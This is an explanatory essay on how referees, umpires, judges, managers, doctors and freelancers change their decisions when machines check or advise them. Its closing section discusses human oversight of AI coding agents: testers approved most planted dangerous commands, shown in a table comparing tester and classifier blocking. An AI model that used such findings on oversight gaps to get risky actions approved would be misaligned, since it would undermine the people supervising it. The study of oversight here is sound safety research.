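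| Format | Batters who were out and given out | Batters who were not out but given out |
|---|---|---|
| Four-day matches | 96.20% | 0.87% |
| T20, a format lasting about three hours | 86.15% | 2.04% |

Umpires made more mistakes of both kinds in T20, so their sensitivity was lower, with a d′ of about 3.1 against 4.2 in four-day matches. Their threshold for giving a batter out was also higher. Adie suggests that larger crowds put more pressure on umpires, or that umpires unconsciously avoid ending an entertaining innings. If most appeals are unjustified, some of the caution may just reflect what umpires have come to expect, as with baseball's two-strike counts.

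Challenged decisions seem at first to show the opposite. *What Technology Says About Decision-Making* (Shivakumar, 2018) examined 1,201 challenges in Test matches, the longest form of international cricket, between 2009 and 2014. Third umpires reversed 310 of the decisions (26%) and were more likely to reverse an "out" than a "not out". An earlier version of the research, summarised in Chicago Booth Review's *How well do umpires make decisions* (2015), found that a challenged leg-before-wicket (lbw) decision was 75% to 182% more likely to be reversed if the umpire had said "out". Shivakumar concluded that umpires' lbw mistakes had been biased against batters.

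The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. If 150 of the batters in 1,000 lbw appeals were really out, umpires with the error rates from four-day matches would wrongly give about seven batters out and about six not out. Roughly 5% of their 152 or so "out" decisions would be wrong, compared with 0.7% of their 848 or so "not out" decisions. A cautious umpire's "out" can therefore be much more likely to be wrong than their "not out", because so few of the batters are really out.

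The review rules widen the gap in reversal rates between "out" and "not out" decisions. A third umpire can reverse an "out" if the projection shows the ball just missing, but can reverse a "not out" only if it shows a substantial hit. Batters also often know whether the ball touched their bat, which would rule out lbw, while the fielding captain has to guess. The higher reversal rate for "out" decisions is therefore a poor measure of which way umpires lean. Adie and colleagues' figures are better evidence because they cover all decisions, challenged or not, but they compare formats and do not show whether review changed anything.

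### India's refusal as a natural experiment

For several years, Test series used the review system only if both countries' boards agreed. India's board objected to it, particularly to ball tracking, and did not accept the full system until late 2016. Neutral umpires worked in India's matches and in other countries', so the same umpire could judge lbw appeals with review one month and without it the next. Baseball umpires were in a similar position when only some parks had QuesTec cameras.

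A good study would compare the same umpires' initial calls in matches with and without review, on balls with similar projected paths. Neither Shivakumar nor Adie and colleagues make this comparison. Shivakumar's data consist of challenges, which occur only in matches with review.

Counting lbw dismissals would be much easier but would not settle the question. If more batters were out lbw in matches with review, umpires may have learned from ball tracking that more balls hit the stumps than they had thought. But bowlers may instead have aimed at the stumps more often because they could now challenge, or batters may have stopped using their front leg to block balls from slow bowlers. Some of the extra dismissals would also be not-out calls reversed on review. India's matches differed in other ways as well, because many were played on pitches that suited slow bowling. As with QuesTec, umpires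 could also have applied what they learned in one kind of match to the other.

Comparing Indian matches before and after India accepted review isn't a clean test either. In October 2016, weeks before India began a trial of the system, the ICC made it easier for review to reverse a "not out" by widening the target that half the ball had to hit. Any later change in Indian matches could come from review, the wider target, or both.

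On-field umpires used to have to check whether the bowler's front foot had landed legally before looking up to judge the ball. Under the ECB's *DRS 2026* (2026), the current protocol for matches in England and Wales, the third umpire checks the bowler's feet on replays. With one less thing to watch, on-field umpires might judge lbw appeals better even if nobody could challenge their decisions.

Even the system's direct benefit is open to dispute. *Upstairs and Downstairs* separates the technology's lbw mistakes from the umpire's, and argues that spending the same effort on better umpires could bring equal gains at lower cost. That would require umpires to improve by themselves, as baseball's did when the league graded them privately.

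### When the first decision deserves protection

Favouring the first decision could help officials keep judging for themselves. Under a clear-and-obvious standard, review corrects almost no borderline mistakes but a high proportion of blatant ones. A referee facing a doubtful penalty appeal should therefore decide much as if there were no review, because the decision will probably stand. In baseball, by contrast, review reverses a challenged call that is wrong by a fraction of an inch as surely as one that is wrong by three inches.

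The argument fails if the referee does not treat the decision as final. The VAR can still bring play back after a referee turns down a penalty appeal, so a referee in doubt may be tempted to say no and wait. The VAR then checks only for a clear error, finds none, and lets the refusal stand. Each official has relied on the other, so neither has decided whether it was a penalty. This could explain the many penalties not given on the panel's list, but so could ordinary caution.

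The presumption's effect on accuracy also depends on how the referee reached the decision. Suppose the replay alone makes it 60% likely that there should have been a penalty, and the referee said no. If referees are right about 80% of such incidents, and judge them independently of the VAR, combining the referee's decision with the replay by Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 27%. The VAR should then let the decision stand. But if the referee says no to every doubtful appeal and leaves the rest to the VAR, the refusal adds no information. The probability stays at 60%, so letting the decision stand will be a mistake more often than not.

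## Officials who pass on the machine's call

When a machine makes every call, the official announces the calls and is supposed to notice if the machine fails. Tennis umpires now do this at most big tournaments, and plate umpires have done it in South Korea's top baseball league since 2024. Officials handled failures badly at Wimbledon in July 2025 and at a Korean ballpark in April 2024. These incidents show that this can happen, but not how often. Both came to light partly by luck, because the Wimbledon ball landed far out on an important point and a microphone was on in Korea.

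### Three missing calls on Centre Court

On 6 July 2025, in Wimbledon's first year without line judges, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia played Sonay Kartal of Britain in the fourth round. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was serving and one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a backhand past the baseline. A recorded voice should have called it out, but no call came. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play to check whether the system was working. He spent about a minute on the telephone, according to TNT Sports (2025), while replays showed the ball had landed well out. He then announced that the system had been unable to track the point and ordered the players to replay it. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game. "They stole it," Pavlyuchenkova told Helwerth. She later won the match.

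The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, first said that an operator had deactivated the system for that point and that the umpire had "followed the established process", according to EssentiallySports. Later that day, according to BBC's *'Human error'*, the club said instead that someone had switched off tracking on part of the server's side of the court for a whole game, and that the system had missed three calls. Helwerth had made two of those calls himself without knowing that tracking was off.

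Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, said the next day that staff shut the system down between matches and that someone had accidentally done so during this one. She also said that the review official and the Hawk-Eye official should have told Helwerth that tracking was off, according to AP's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025).

A chair umpire's authority over a line call depends on who or what made it. The table combines the rule the BBC quotes for missing calls, the procedures in ITF (2025), and the account of electronic calling on clay in *No ELC at Roland Garros?* (2026).

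| Who made the call | What the chair umpire may do |
|---|---|
| A line judge | Overrule a clear mistake, but only at once and never because a player protests; on clay, also inspect the ball mark |
| The electronic system | Accept the call |
| Nobody, because the system missed the ball | Make the call, or have the players replay the point if unable to tell |
| Nobody, because the system is down | Stop the match; the supervisor or referee decides how to continue, and may have the umpire call every line |

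Helwerth could therefore have called the ball out and given Pavlyuchenkova the game. Bolton said so too, and assumed that Helwerth felt he "had not seen it properly". Pavlyuchenkova said that Helwerth told her afterwards he had seen it out, and she thought he "probably was scared to take such a big decision". Neither account comes from Helwerth himself, and the decision had just gone against Pavlyuchenkova.

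Inattention is a poor explanation for what Helwerth did, because he had called two other balls in the same game and stopped play on the third. If anyone's attention lapsed, it was more likely that of the review official in the booth, who is responsible for monitoring the system. Feng Li, a professor of information management, argued in an article posted by Armstrong (2025) that combining people with machines makes it less clear who is responsible. At Wimbledon, three officials could each have assumed that someone else would notice a fault. The rule on missing calls did let the umpire override the system, although Li thought the tournament offered no human override.

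That override was hard to use because the system announces only balls that land out. It is silent both when a ball lands in and when someone has switched it off. An umpire who thinks a ball was out has to decide whether the silence is an "in" call, which he must accept, or means the system isn't working, so he must make the call himself.

When the system stays silent, it usually makes sense for the umpire to accept that the ball was in. Suppose he is 95% sure that a ball was out, and that the system misses one in every 1,000 balls that land out. Based on what he saw, the odds are 19 to 1 that the ball was out, but given the silence, they are about 50 to 1 that it was in. If the ball landed so far out that he is 99.99% sure, the odds are still about 10 to 1 that it was out, and he should suspect a fault. Once the booth confirms that tracking was off, the silence is no longer evidence that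 the ball was in, and he should rely on what he saw.

If Helwerth did see the ball out, the replay is hard to justify after the telephone call. He may have feared making a big decision, or he may have acted out of habit. Umpires learn to overrule a line judge at almost the same moment as the mistake or not at all, and never in response to a protest. Helwerth would have been calling this ball out more than a minute late, after a player had stopped to complain. The rule on missing calls allowed that, but it may have felt like something an umpire must never do. A replay also spared him from choosing between the players, although Pavlyuchenkova then lost a game that she should already have won.

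Umpires can take over without difficulty when everyone knows the machine has failed. Mirra Andreeva was serving for a match in Madrid in April 2025 when a power cut hit the city. The umpire agreed to call the lines, and Andreeva came back from 15–40 to win, according to WTA's *Still seeing it, still calling it* (2025).

### What Wimbledon changed

The club said in 2025 that it had reviewed its processes and made changes, and Sky Sports reported that some of these were to the Hawk-Eye system. All England Club's *Celebrating 100 Days to Go Until The Championships 2026* (2026) announced two more changes for 2026. Scoreboards on every court would show "out" and "fault" calls, and players on six courts could request unlimited video reviews of some of the chair umpire's judgments, such as whether a ball had bounced twice. Reuters' *Tennis-Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026) noted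 that players still could not challenge the electronic line calls.

An umpire on those courts therefore makes double-bounce calls that can be reviewed, but normally just accepts the machine's line calls.

The scoreboard display should help anyone who cannot hear the recorded voice, but it might not reveal a failure like the one in 2025. A display that shows only "out" and "fault" is blank when a ball lands in, and presumably also when tracking is off. The umpire could tell the two apart if a light stayed on only while the system was tracking. Without such a light, the umpire still depends on the booth to report a failure. Grand Slam Tennis' *2026 Official Grand Slam Rule Book* (2026) requires the review official to monitor the system and report any malfunction immediately, as should have happened in 2025.

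### A strike announced as a ball

Korean plate umpires hear the machine's call through an earpiece, as umpires did in the American minor leagues. At the start of the 2024 season, each club also had a tablet that showed the calls after a delay. The Korea Times' *Baseball league removes umpires from assignments* (2024) put the delay at several seconds, but a club official quoted in Bulley's *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic* (2024) said it could be 20 seconds to a minute.

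On 14 April 2024 the NC Dinos were playing the Samsung Lions in Daegu. In the third inning, the Dinos' pitcher threw a fastball over the outer part of the plate. The machine called a strike, but the umpire, Moon Seong-hoon, announced a ball. By the time the Dinos' manager had seen the strike on his tablet and come out to object, his pitcher had thrown three more pitches. A team had to appeal before the next pitch, so he was too late.

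Moon talked with the crew chief, Lee Min-ho, and the third-base umpire, Chu Pyung-ho. A broadcast microphone picked up Lee saying, "We should tell people you heard the 'ball' call," and that this was their only way out. Moon agreed. Lee then told the crowd that the plate umpire had heard "ball", that the monitor showed a strike, and that the original call would stand because the appeal was late. The league later confirmed that the machine had called a strike.

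The league took all three umpires off its games the next day. On 19 April it dismissed Lee, the strongest penalty it had ever given an umpire, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Highest Level of Disciplinary Action in History*. It suspended Moon and Chu for three months without pay (The Korea Times, 2024).

Nobody has established why Moon announced the wrong call. Bulley suggests that Moon may have misheard the earpiece, ignored it, forgotten to wait for it or briefly lost concentration. Lost attention is therefore only a reasonable guess in this case.

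The reason for the cover-up is clearer. The call would have stood anyway because the appeal was late, so the false explanation only shifted the blame. An official who relays a machine's calls has an excuse that other officials lack, but only if nobody can check what he heard. Blaming a mistake on the earpiece presumably does him less harm than admitting to it.

Two changes made it harder for a wrongly announced call to stand. The league allowed an official at the ballpark to step in when the umpire did not receive a call clearly, and it promised every dugout a device to relay the machine's calls in real time. With the old tablets, a manager might not see a wrongly announced call until after the next pitch, so the fraction of these mistakes that were corrected must have been close to zero. With the new devices, the dugouts could check the umpire on every pitch and still have time to appeal.

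### When the machine's answer looks wrong

Umpires in Korea had to get used to announcing calls they would not have made themselves. In *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball Strike System in Professional Baseball*, Lee, Han and Ko (2024) compared umpires' calls from 2021 to 2023 with the machine's calls in the first half of the 2024 season, across 2,515 games. They looked closely at pitches within three inches of the edge of the zone, and the table shows how often these were called strikes.

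| Pitch location | Umpires, 2023 | Machine, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Just inside the top of the zone | 57.3% | 79.8% |
| Just inside the bottom | 54.4% | 68.8% |
| Just below the zone | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| Forkballs just inside the edge nearest a right-handed batter | 53.6% | 97.7% |

When strike zones were fitted to all the calls, the machine's was narrower, higher and more rectangular than the umpires', and its boundary was much sharper. Umpires also differed from one another.

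The machine was more consistent than the first two rows suggest. The study used one zone height for every batter, based on an average height of 180 cm, but the real zone varies by batter. Some of the machine's apparent misses at the top and bottom of the zone were probably correct calls on tall or short batters.

These differences make it harder for an umpire to notice a fault. If the earpiece regularly gives a different call from the one he would have made, a surprising call is not evidence of an error. He learns to announce what he hears, and near the edge of the zone he will usually be right to do so. Only a call that is wrong by a wide margin would stand out. The pitch in Daegu was over the outer part of the plate, so Moon could have called what he saw, as he would have a year earlier.

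Taking the decision away from umpires may also have removed some favouritism. A University of Michigan study by Jimin Song and Richard Paulsen, described in Popular Science, found that prominent Korean batters walked less and struck out more in 2024 than in the year before. Their overall hitting results changed less. Those results would probably have worsened too if the batters had simply had a bad year, so the pattern suggests that umpires used to give them the benefit of the doubt. The study found no similar pattern among star pitchers.

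Lee, Han and Ko's data for 2024 cover 122,632 pitches, including those that batters swung at. The Daegu pitch is one known mistake among them, but other wrongly relayed calls could easily have gone unnoticed while the dugout tablets lagged.

### Ball marks on clay

The men's tour began using electronic calling at all its events in 2025, including those on clay, where umpires used to settle disputes by inspecting the ball mark. In Madrid that April, the system let a shot by Alejandro Davidovich Fokina stand, but Alexander Zverev thought it had landed well out. He asked the umpire, Mohamed Lahyani, to look at the mark. "From here, I cannot tell," Lahyani replied, according to Pagliaro (2025), and he told Zverev to accept the call. Zverev photographed the mark with his phone and received a warning for unsportsmanlike conduct. He said the ball had missed by "four-five centimetres" (Sridhar, 2025,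 *Tennis-The camera never lies*).

An error that large would be more than ten times the system's usual error of a few millimetres, so either the tracking failed badly on that shot or the mark was misleading. According to Ubiratã Online (2026), the men's tour said it knew of no defect and that marks can look different depending on the surface. Balls flatten as they land, and the loose brick dust on the court varies in depth, so a mark does not always show exactly where the ball touched, and Zverev's photograph is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

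Reports often pair this dispute with one in Stuttgart the same month, when Aryna Sabalenka also photographed a mark. The WTA attributes the Stuttgart call to the electronic system, but Ubiratã Online reports that the tournament still had line judges. The umpire inspected the mark, which fits the second account better, so the case is poor evidence about deference to a machine.

The same problem arose in Madrid again in April 2026. A serve by Zheng Qinwen stood as an ace under electronic calling, and Elena Rybakina pointed to a mark that seemed clearly out. The umpire, Julie Kjendlie, told her that with electronic calling "that's what I have to go with". According to SuperSport (2026), Rybakina said afterwards that there was "no mark even close to what the TV showed". Zverev also stopped during a rally at that tournament because he thought a ball had landed beyond the baseline without a call,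 and the chair umpire gave him the same answer.

The rules gave Lahyani and Kjendlie no authority to overrule the machine, so their answers don't necessarily mean that they were afraid to contradict it or had stopped paying attention. These disputes cannot show whether umpires would defer if they had a choice, because the call would have been the same whatever they thought of the mark.

Letting umpires overrule the system could make the calls better or worse. Suppose that in 100,000 calls on clay, the system makes 10 gross errors and another 100 calls that are correct but look plainly wrong from the mark the ball leaves. An umpire who overruled the system whenever the mark seemed to contradict it would correct 10 calls and spoil 100. If only 5 correct calls looked wrong, the umpire would correct 10 and spoil 5. The disputes in Madrid do not reveal either number, because players protest only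 the calls that hurt them.

The French Open could help to supply them. It kept its line judges for 2026, as Sky Sports' *French Open will retain human line judges for 2026* reported, and its umpires still inspect marks. Television also shows tracking images of some of the same balls. In the 2024 men's final, the umpire inspected a mark and ruled a second serve by Carlos Alcaraz in, but the replay showed it out by less than the system's margin of error. A researcher with tracking data for every inspected mark could measure how often, and by how much, the umpires and the system disagree. Disagreements of a few millimetres would show little, since either could be wrong, but the researcher could check larger ones against video of the bounce.

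## Workers outside sport whose decisions a machine checks

People in other jobs also decide differently when a machine evaluates or advises them. Bail judges became more lenient when an official recommendation supported it, and online workers turned down good advice when an evaluator could see them taking it. But none of the main studies reproduces the conditions of a tennis challenge, in which a person decides first, knows that a machine may reverse the decision, and leaves a record of the original call. The machine is involved at a different point in the decision in each job, which limits what each study can show.

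| Work | When the machine acts | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Writing captions | After the worker, as a judge | Whether the judge was ChatGPT or a person |
| Pricing clothes | Before the manager, and in a trial also after | Whether the manager's price took effect |
| Sorting blurred pictures | Between the worker's first and final answers | Whether an evaluator saw how often the worker switched to the AI's answer |
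| Setting bail | Before the judge | Whether a recommendation came with the risk rating |
| Colonoscopy | During the examination | Whether doctors had been working with AI |

### An AI judge for written work

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to caption 20 photographs of daily life. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on the tennis study, told 105 randomly chosen workers that ChatGPT would grade their captions for interest, effort and accuracy, and told the other 103 that a graduate student would. A caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar. Workers competed only with others who had the same judge, so a lenient judge gave nobody an advantage.

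ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption, whichever judge the worker had been expecting.

| Average per caption | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time spent | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

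The two sets of grades disagree about which group did better overall, but both favour the group without an AI judge when they compare captions of equal length. Almog and colleagues therefore conclude that quality fell under the AI judge. The students gave about one extra point per 100 characters, so the workers with an AI judge, who wrote 22 more characters, should have scored 0.22 points higher. They scored only 0.10 higher, 0.12 less than the length of their captions would predict. But length is part of what these workers produced, so an employer who shared the students' taste for detail would have slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT.

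Pasted text suggests that a worker had outside help, often from a chatbot. Twenty-six people pasted in at least 18 of the 20 rounds and account for roughly three-quarters of all the pasted captions. When each worker is counted once, the difference in pasting between the groups is only about two standard errors, so it is less certain than the thousands of captions make it look. Pasting also explains the time saved. Workers who typed their own captions took about as long for either judge, which is some evidence that they were no less careful when the judge was a machine.

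Workers with a human judge said a high score would make them happier (4.41 on a five-point scale, against 4.09 for workers with a machine judge). Perhaps people value praise from a machine less, though a survey answer is weak evidence for that.

This arrangement resembles baseball's private grading more than a challenge system, because the judge affected pay and never changed a caption. Everyone had a judge, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing a human judge with a machine, but not the effect of adding a machine judge where there was none. Grading by the three students cost $6,480, and grading by ChatGPT cost $11.67. Even compared with a single student, AI grading would save about 52 cents a caption, which an employer could weigh against any harm from the change in how people wrote.

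### Blocking a manager's price

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets the discount on most products in each country. Category managers, who each follow one part of the range, can override it, but only to lower the price, and they set one discount for all countries. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if the company blocked some of these overrides, which at the time covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

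The company's software could predict the difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days and blocked a random selection of overrides from the half with the worst predicted effect on margin. The second ran for 13 days on about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of the prediction.

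| Effect of blocking | Overrides with poor predictions | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

The 237% is less dramatic than it looks because it is calculated from a small base. Some of these products were losing money, which cancelled part of the profit on others.

In the second experiment, blocking the overrides with better predictions reduced profit. Managers evidently had knowledge of fashion that the algorithm lacked, and always enforcing the algorithm's price would have wasted it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports similar variation among bail judges, 90% of whom did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the remaining 10% did better.

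The managers in the first experiment did not know that the company was blocking their prices, so they could not respond. The result is therefore a fixed-decision estimate, the term used in the tennis calculation for the benefit of review if people carry on as before. A permanent filter might change what managers propose. A manager who trusted it might try riskier discounts and rely on the software to block the bad ones, a safety-net effect. Another might learn what the filter rejects and stop proposing discounts based on a trend that the software couldn't detect. An estimate that included such responses could be higher or lower than the one Huelden and colleagues measured, and their experiments don't show which.

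### Cover for a lenient decision

In Kentucky, a court officer telephoned a judge within a day of an arrest and described the case before the judge decided on bail. The officer could also say whether a checklist formula rated the defendant's risk of rearrest or of missing court as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The formula stayed the same, and a judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason of a few words.

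*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 cases to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk rating. Before the law introduced the recommendation, judges required no money bail from about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterward, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

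A second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to grant lenient bail just below the cut-off than just above it. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. This increase of 6.2 points equals 39% of the rate of lenient bail just above the cut-off, which was 16%.

Some of that rise may have come from the rating, because the law also required judges to consider it. Albright estimates that they had already been using it in about 80% of cases. If the whole 6.5-point gap before the law came from the rating, its effect in a case where the judge used it would be 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points. Extending it to the other 20% of cases would add 1.6 points, which leaves 4.6 for the recommendation, a rise of 29%. Albright gives the range as 30% to 40%.

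The proposed explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature advised release. Suppose, in the model used for line calls, that a mistaken release is four times as bad for the judge as a mistaken detention. The judge should then be 80% sure that a defendant is safe before releasing them. If the recommendation makes a mistaken release half as bad for the judge, 67% is enough, even though the judge has learned nothing new about the defendant.

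Albright also looked at people who faced only minor charges and had none of the listed risk factors. Judges could see without a formula that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for them too, so the recommendation must have done more than provide information. It is less clear whether it worked by shielding judges from blame. They may instead have felt bound to do what the legislature asked, or found it easier to agree during a phone call that lasted a few minutes.

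A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the advice. This does not necessarily contradict Albright, because some defendants released without money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. A large change in what judges order can therefore make a much smaller change in who stays in jail.

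Advice can also support the harsher choice. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' rates of misconduct hardly changed. Whether or not detention was the better choice, following the advice was safer for the judge because voters can see only the mistaken releases.

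### Workers who hid the machine's help

Being watched had the opposite effect on freelancers who sorted pictures. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 of them through the job platform Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" or "bicycle". Workers gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer, and could then switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, that a personnel specialist would score them, and that some of them would get a second job at double the pay.

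For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched answers.

| | Switches hidden | Switches visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose switches were visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the difference in first-answer accuracy could easily be due to chance. They followed the AI less without getting better at spotting its mistakes, and their final answers were worse as a result, even though they knew the specialist had instructions to score them on expected accuracy.

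Almog explains the loss with a threshold. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own answer. If the worker expects to lose marks for relying on the AI, the threshold falls to

0.85 − λ,

where λ is the penalty for each switch, measured in correct answers. To see where that expectation came from, Almog later asked some of the workers to score one another's records and paid them according to how accurate a matched partner then turned out to be. They gave about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 for each percentage point of switching. A worker who expected the same treatment from the specialist would set λ at 0.36 and switch only when less than 49% sure. Someone who was 60% sure would keep their own answer and turn down one with an 85% chance of being right.

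The penalty for switching may be partly justified. A worker's accuracy over fifty pictures has a standard error of about six points, so if two workers both scored 79%, the one who switched less may be more skilled. Either way, workers who tried to avoid the penalty made more mistakes.

Almog also let workers choose a trait to emphasise in their public feedback. When the feedback would disclose their use of AI, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment rose from 11.9% to 25.8%. But they had just read a warning in the instructions that heavy reliance on AI might worry employers, so they may have been responding to that. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record did not change how often they switched.

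The caption writers, too, pasted less when a person was going to judge them. So when others will see their decisions, people seem to lean towards whatever they expect those others to approve of. Judges followed the machine's advice more closely before an election, while freelancers who wanted to look capable relied on it less.

### Skill after working with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor is searching.

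In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published the first direct evidence that doctors who use AI may get worse at finding adenomas without it. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI for some examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, gives the figures for examinations without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

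According to the review, nobody assigned the two periods at random. The season, the kind of patient or some other trend could have changed the result, and three months on either side is a short time. Nobody knows how many adenomas these doctors missed, either. If fewer patients had adenomas in the second period, the doctors would appear to have lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

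| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times their earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate, 0.69 after adjustment, is below that range.

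Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A temporary loss would fit the slow recovery of minor-league umpires after machine calls. But the experienced Norwegians found no more growths with AI than without it. If they had never relied on it, they had no reason to lose skill when they stopped using it. The trial also ignored growths under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones.

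For the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, since more than a year passed between the first and last phases. Three of the seven also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady after the system was introduced, but learning over that time could have hidden a loss there too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better in their own examinations, but the comparison included only six doctors, so differences in talent could account for the result.

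### When having to answer for a decision helps

Psychologists studied how people decide under scrutiny long before machines did the checking. In a 1999 review of that research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that expecting to justify a decision makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must know that they will have to justify it. They must also be unaware of which answer their audience prefers, or they will tend to give that answer. The audience must want accuracy, care about how people reach the decision rather than about a specific outcome, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

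| Condition | Captions for an AI judge | Freelancers with visible switches | Kentucky bail judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferred answer unknown | Largely, though the criteria were public | No, workers expected AI use to count against them | No, the law named it |
| Audience wants accuracy | Yes, along with interest and effort | Yes, by instruction | Partly, since needless detention is invisible |
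| Audience cares about the process | No, it saw only the caption | Only through a count of switches | Barely, a few words were enough to depart from the advice |
| Audience is well informed | Yes, it saw the picture | No, it couldn't tell which switches were sensible | Often not about the individual case |
| Legitimate reason to ask | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zalando's managers do not meet the first condition because they did not know about the filter. The colonoscopy studies barely test the theory because doctors used the AI to help them search and did not have to justify their findings to it.

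The freelancers are the most informative case because Almog changed only what the evaluator could see. Giving the evaluator extra information about how the freelancers worked made the freelancers' decisions worse. This doesn't necessarily count against the idea that attention to process helps, because a count of switches doesn't show the reasons for them. A specialist who had asked why a worker rejected the AI's answer on a particular picture might have had a different effect.

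Lerner and Tetlock added that scrutiny can correct only the mistakes that more attention would prevent. The freelancers looked longer at blurred pictures but saw no more in them. Tennis officials may have had the same problem with the closest serves. They knew in advance that an impartial machine might check their calls, but this could not make a fast serve easier to see.

### Which responses appear outside sport

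The clearest recurring response is a change in how much certainty or doubt people need before they act. Kentucky judges needed less certainty to release a defendant, and freelancers needed more doubt about their own answers before they would switch. In both cases the researchers can explain the change by the consequences of a choice for the person making it, without assuming that anyone's judgment improved. Deference recurs among the judges, but the freelancers' behavior shows that an audience can also discourage it. The evidence on skill loss is mixed, and no study here shows people taking less care because they expected a machine to catch their mistakes.

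Only the sports studies have found people changing their initial decisions when a machine gained the power to reverse them, or adjusting later decisions after a particular reversal. That may be because researchers elsewhere have not yet looked for these effects in the decisions people make before the machine changes them. Zalando could look for them in records it already needs for its experiments, which contain both the price a manager proposed and the price that took effect. It could tell a random half of its managers that the software might block their prices, then compare the two groups' proposals before any were blocked.

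## People who oversee AI systems while a machine checks them

People who oversee AI systems can be in much the same position as a tennis official under Hawk-Eye review. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, proposes an action, and a human overseer approves or blocks it. A second AI system then checks the overseer's decision and can reverse it. The best published figures on how people oversee agents come from software development, where users approve almost everything their coding agents ask to do and miss most of the dangerous requests that researchers plant. The studies behind these figures did not test whether people decide differently when they know a machine can reverse their decisions.

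### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure had reached 97% by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99%, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent on a practice project. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands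 to its classifier, an AI system that decides which actions to allow.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the classifier had checked the testers' approvals, it would have stopped 800 of the 910 mistaken ones, a correction fraction of 88%. The other 110 dangerous commands would have got through, compared with 116 if the classifier had worked alone, so adding the testers would have stopped only six more.

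This is a fixed-decision estimate, because the testers did not know about any later check. They had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic did not report how often the testers blocked safe commands.

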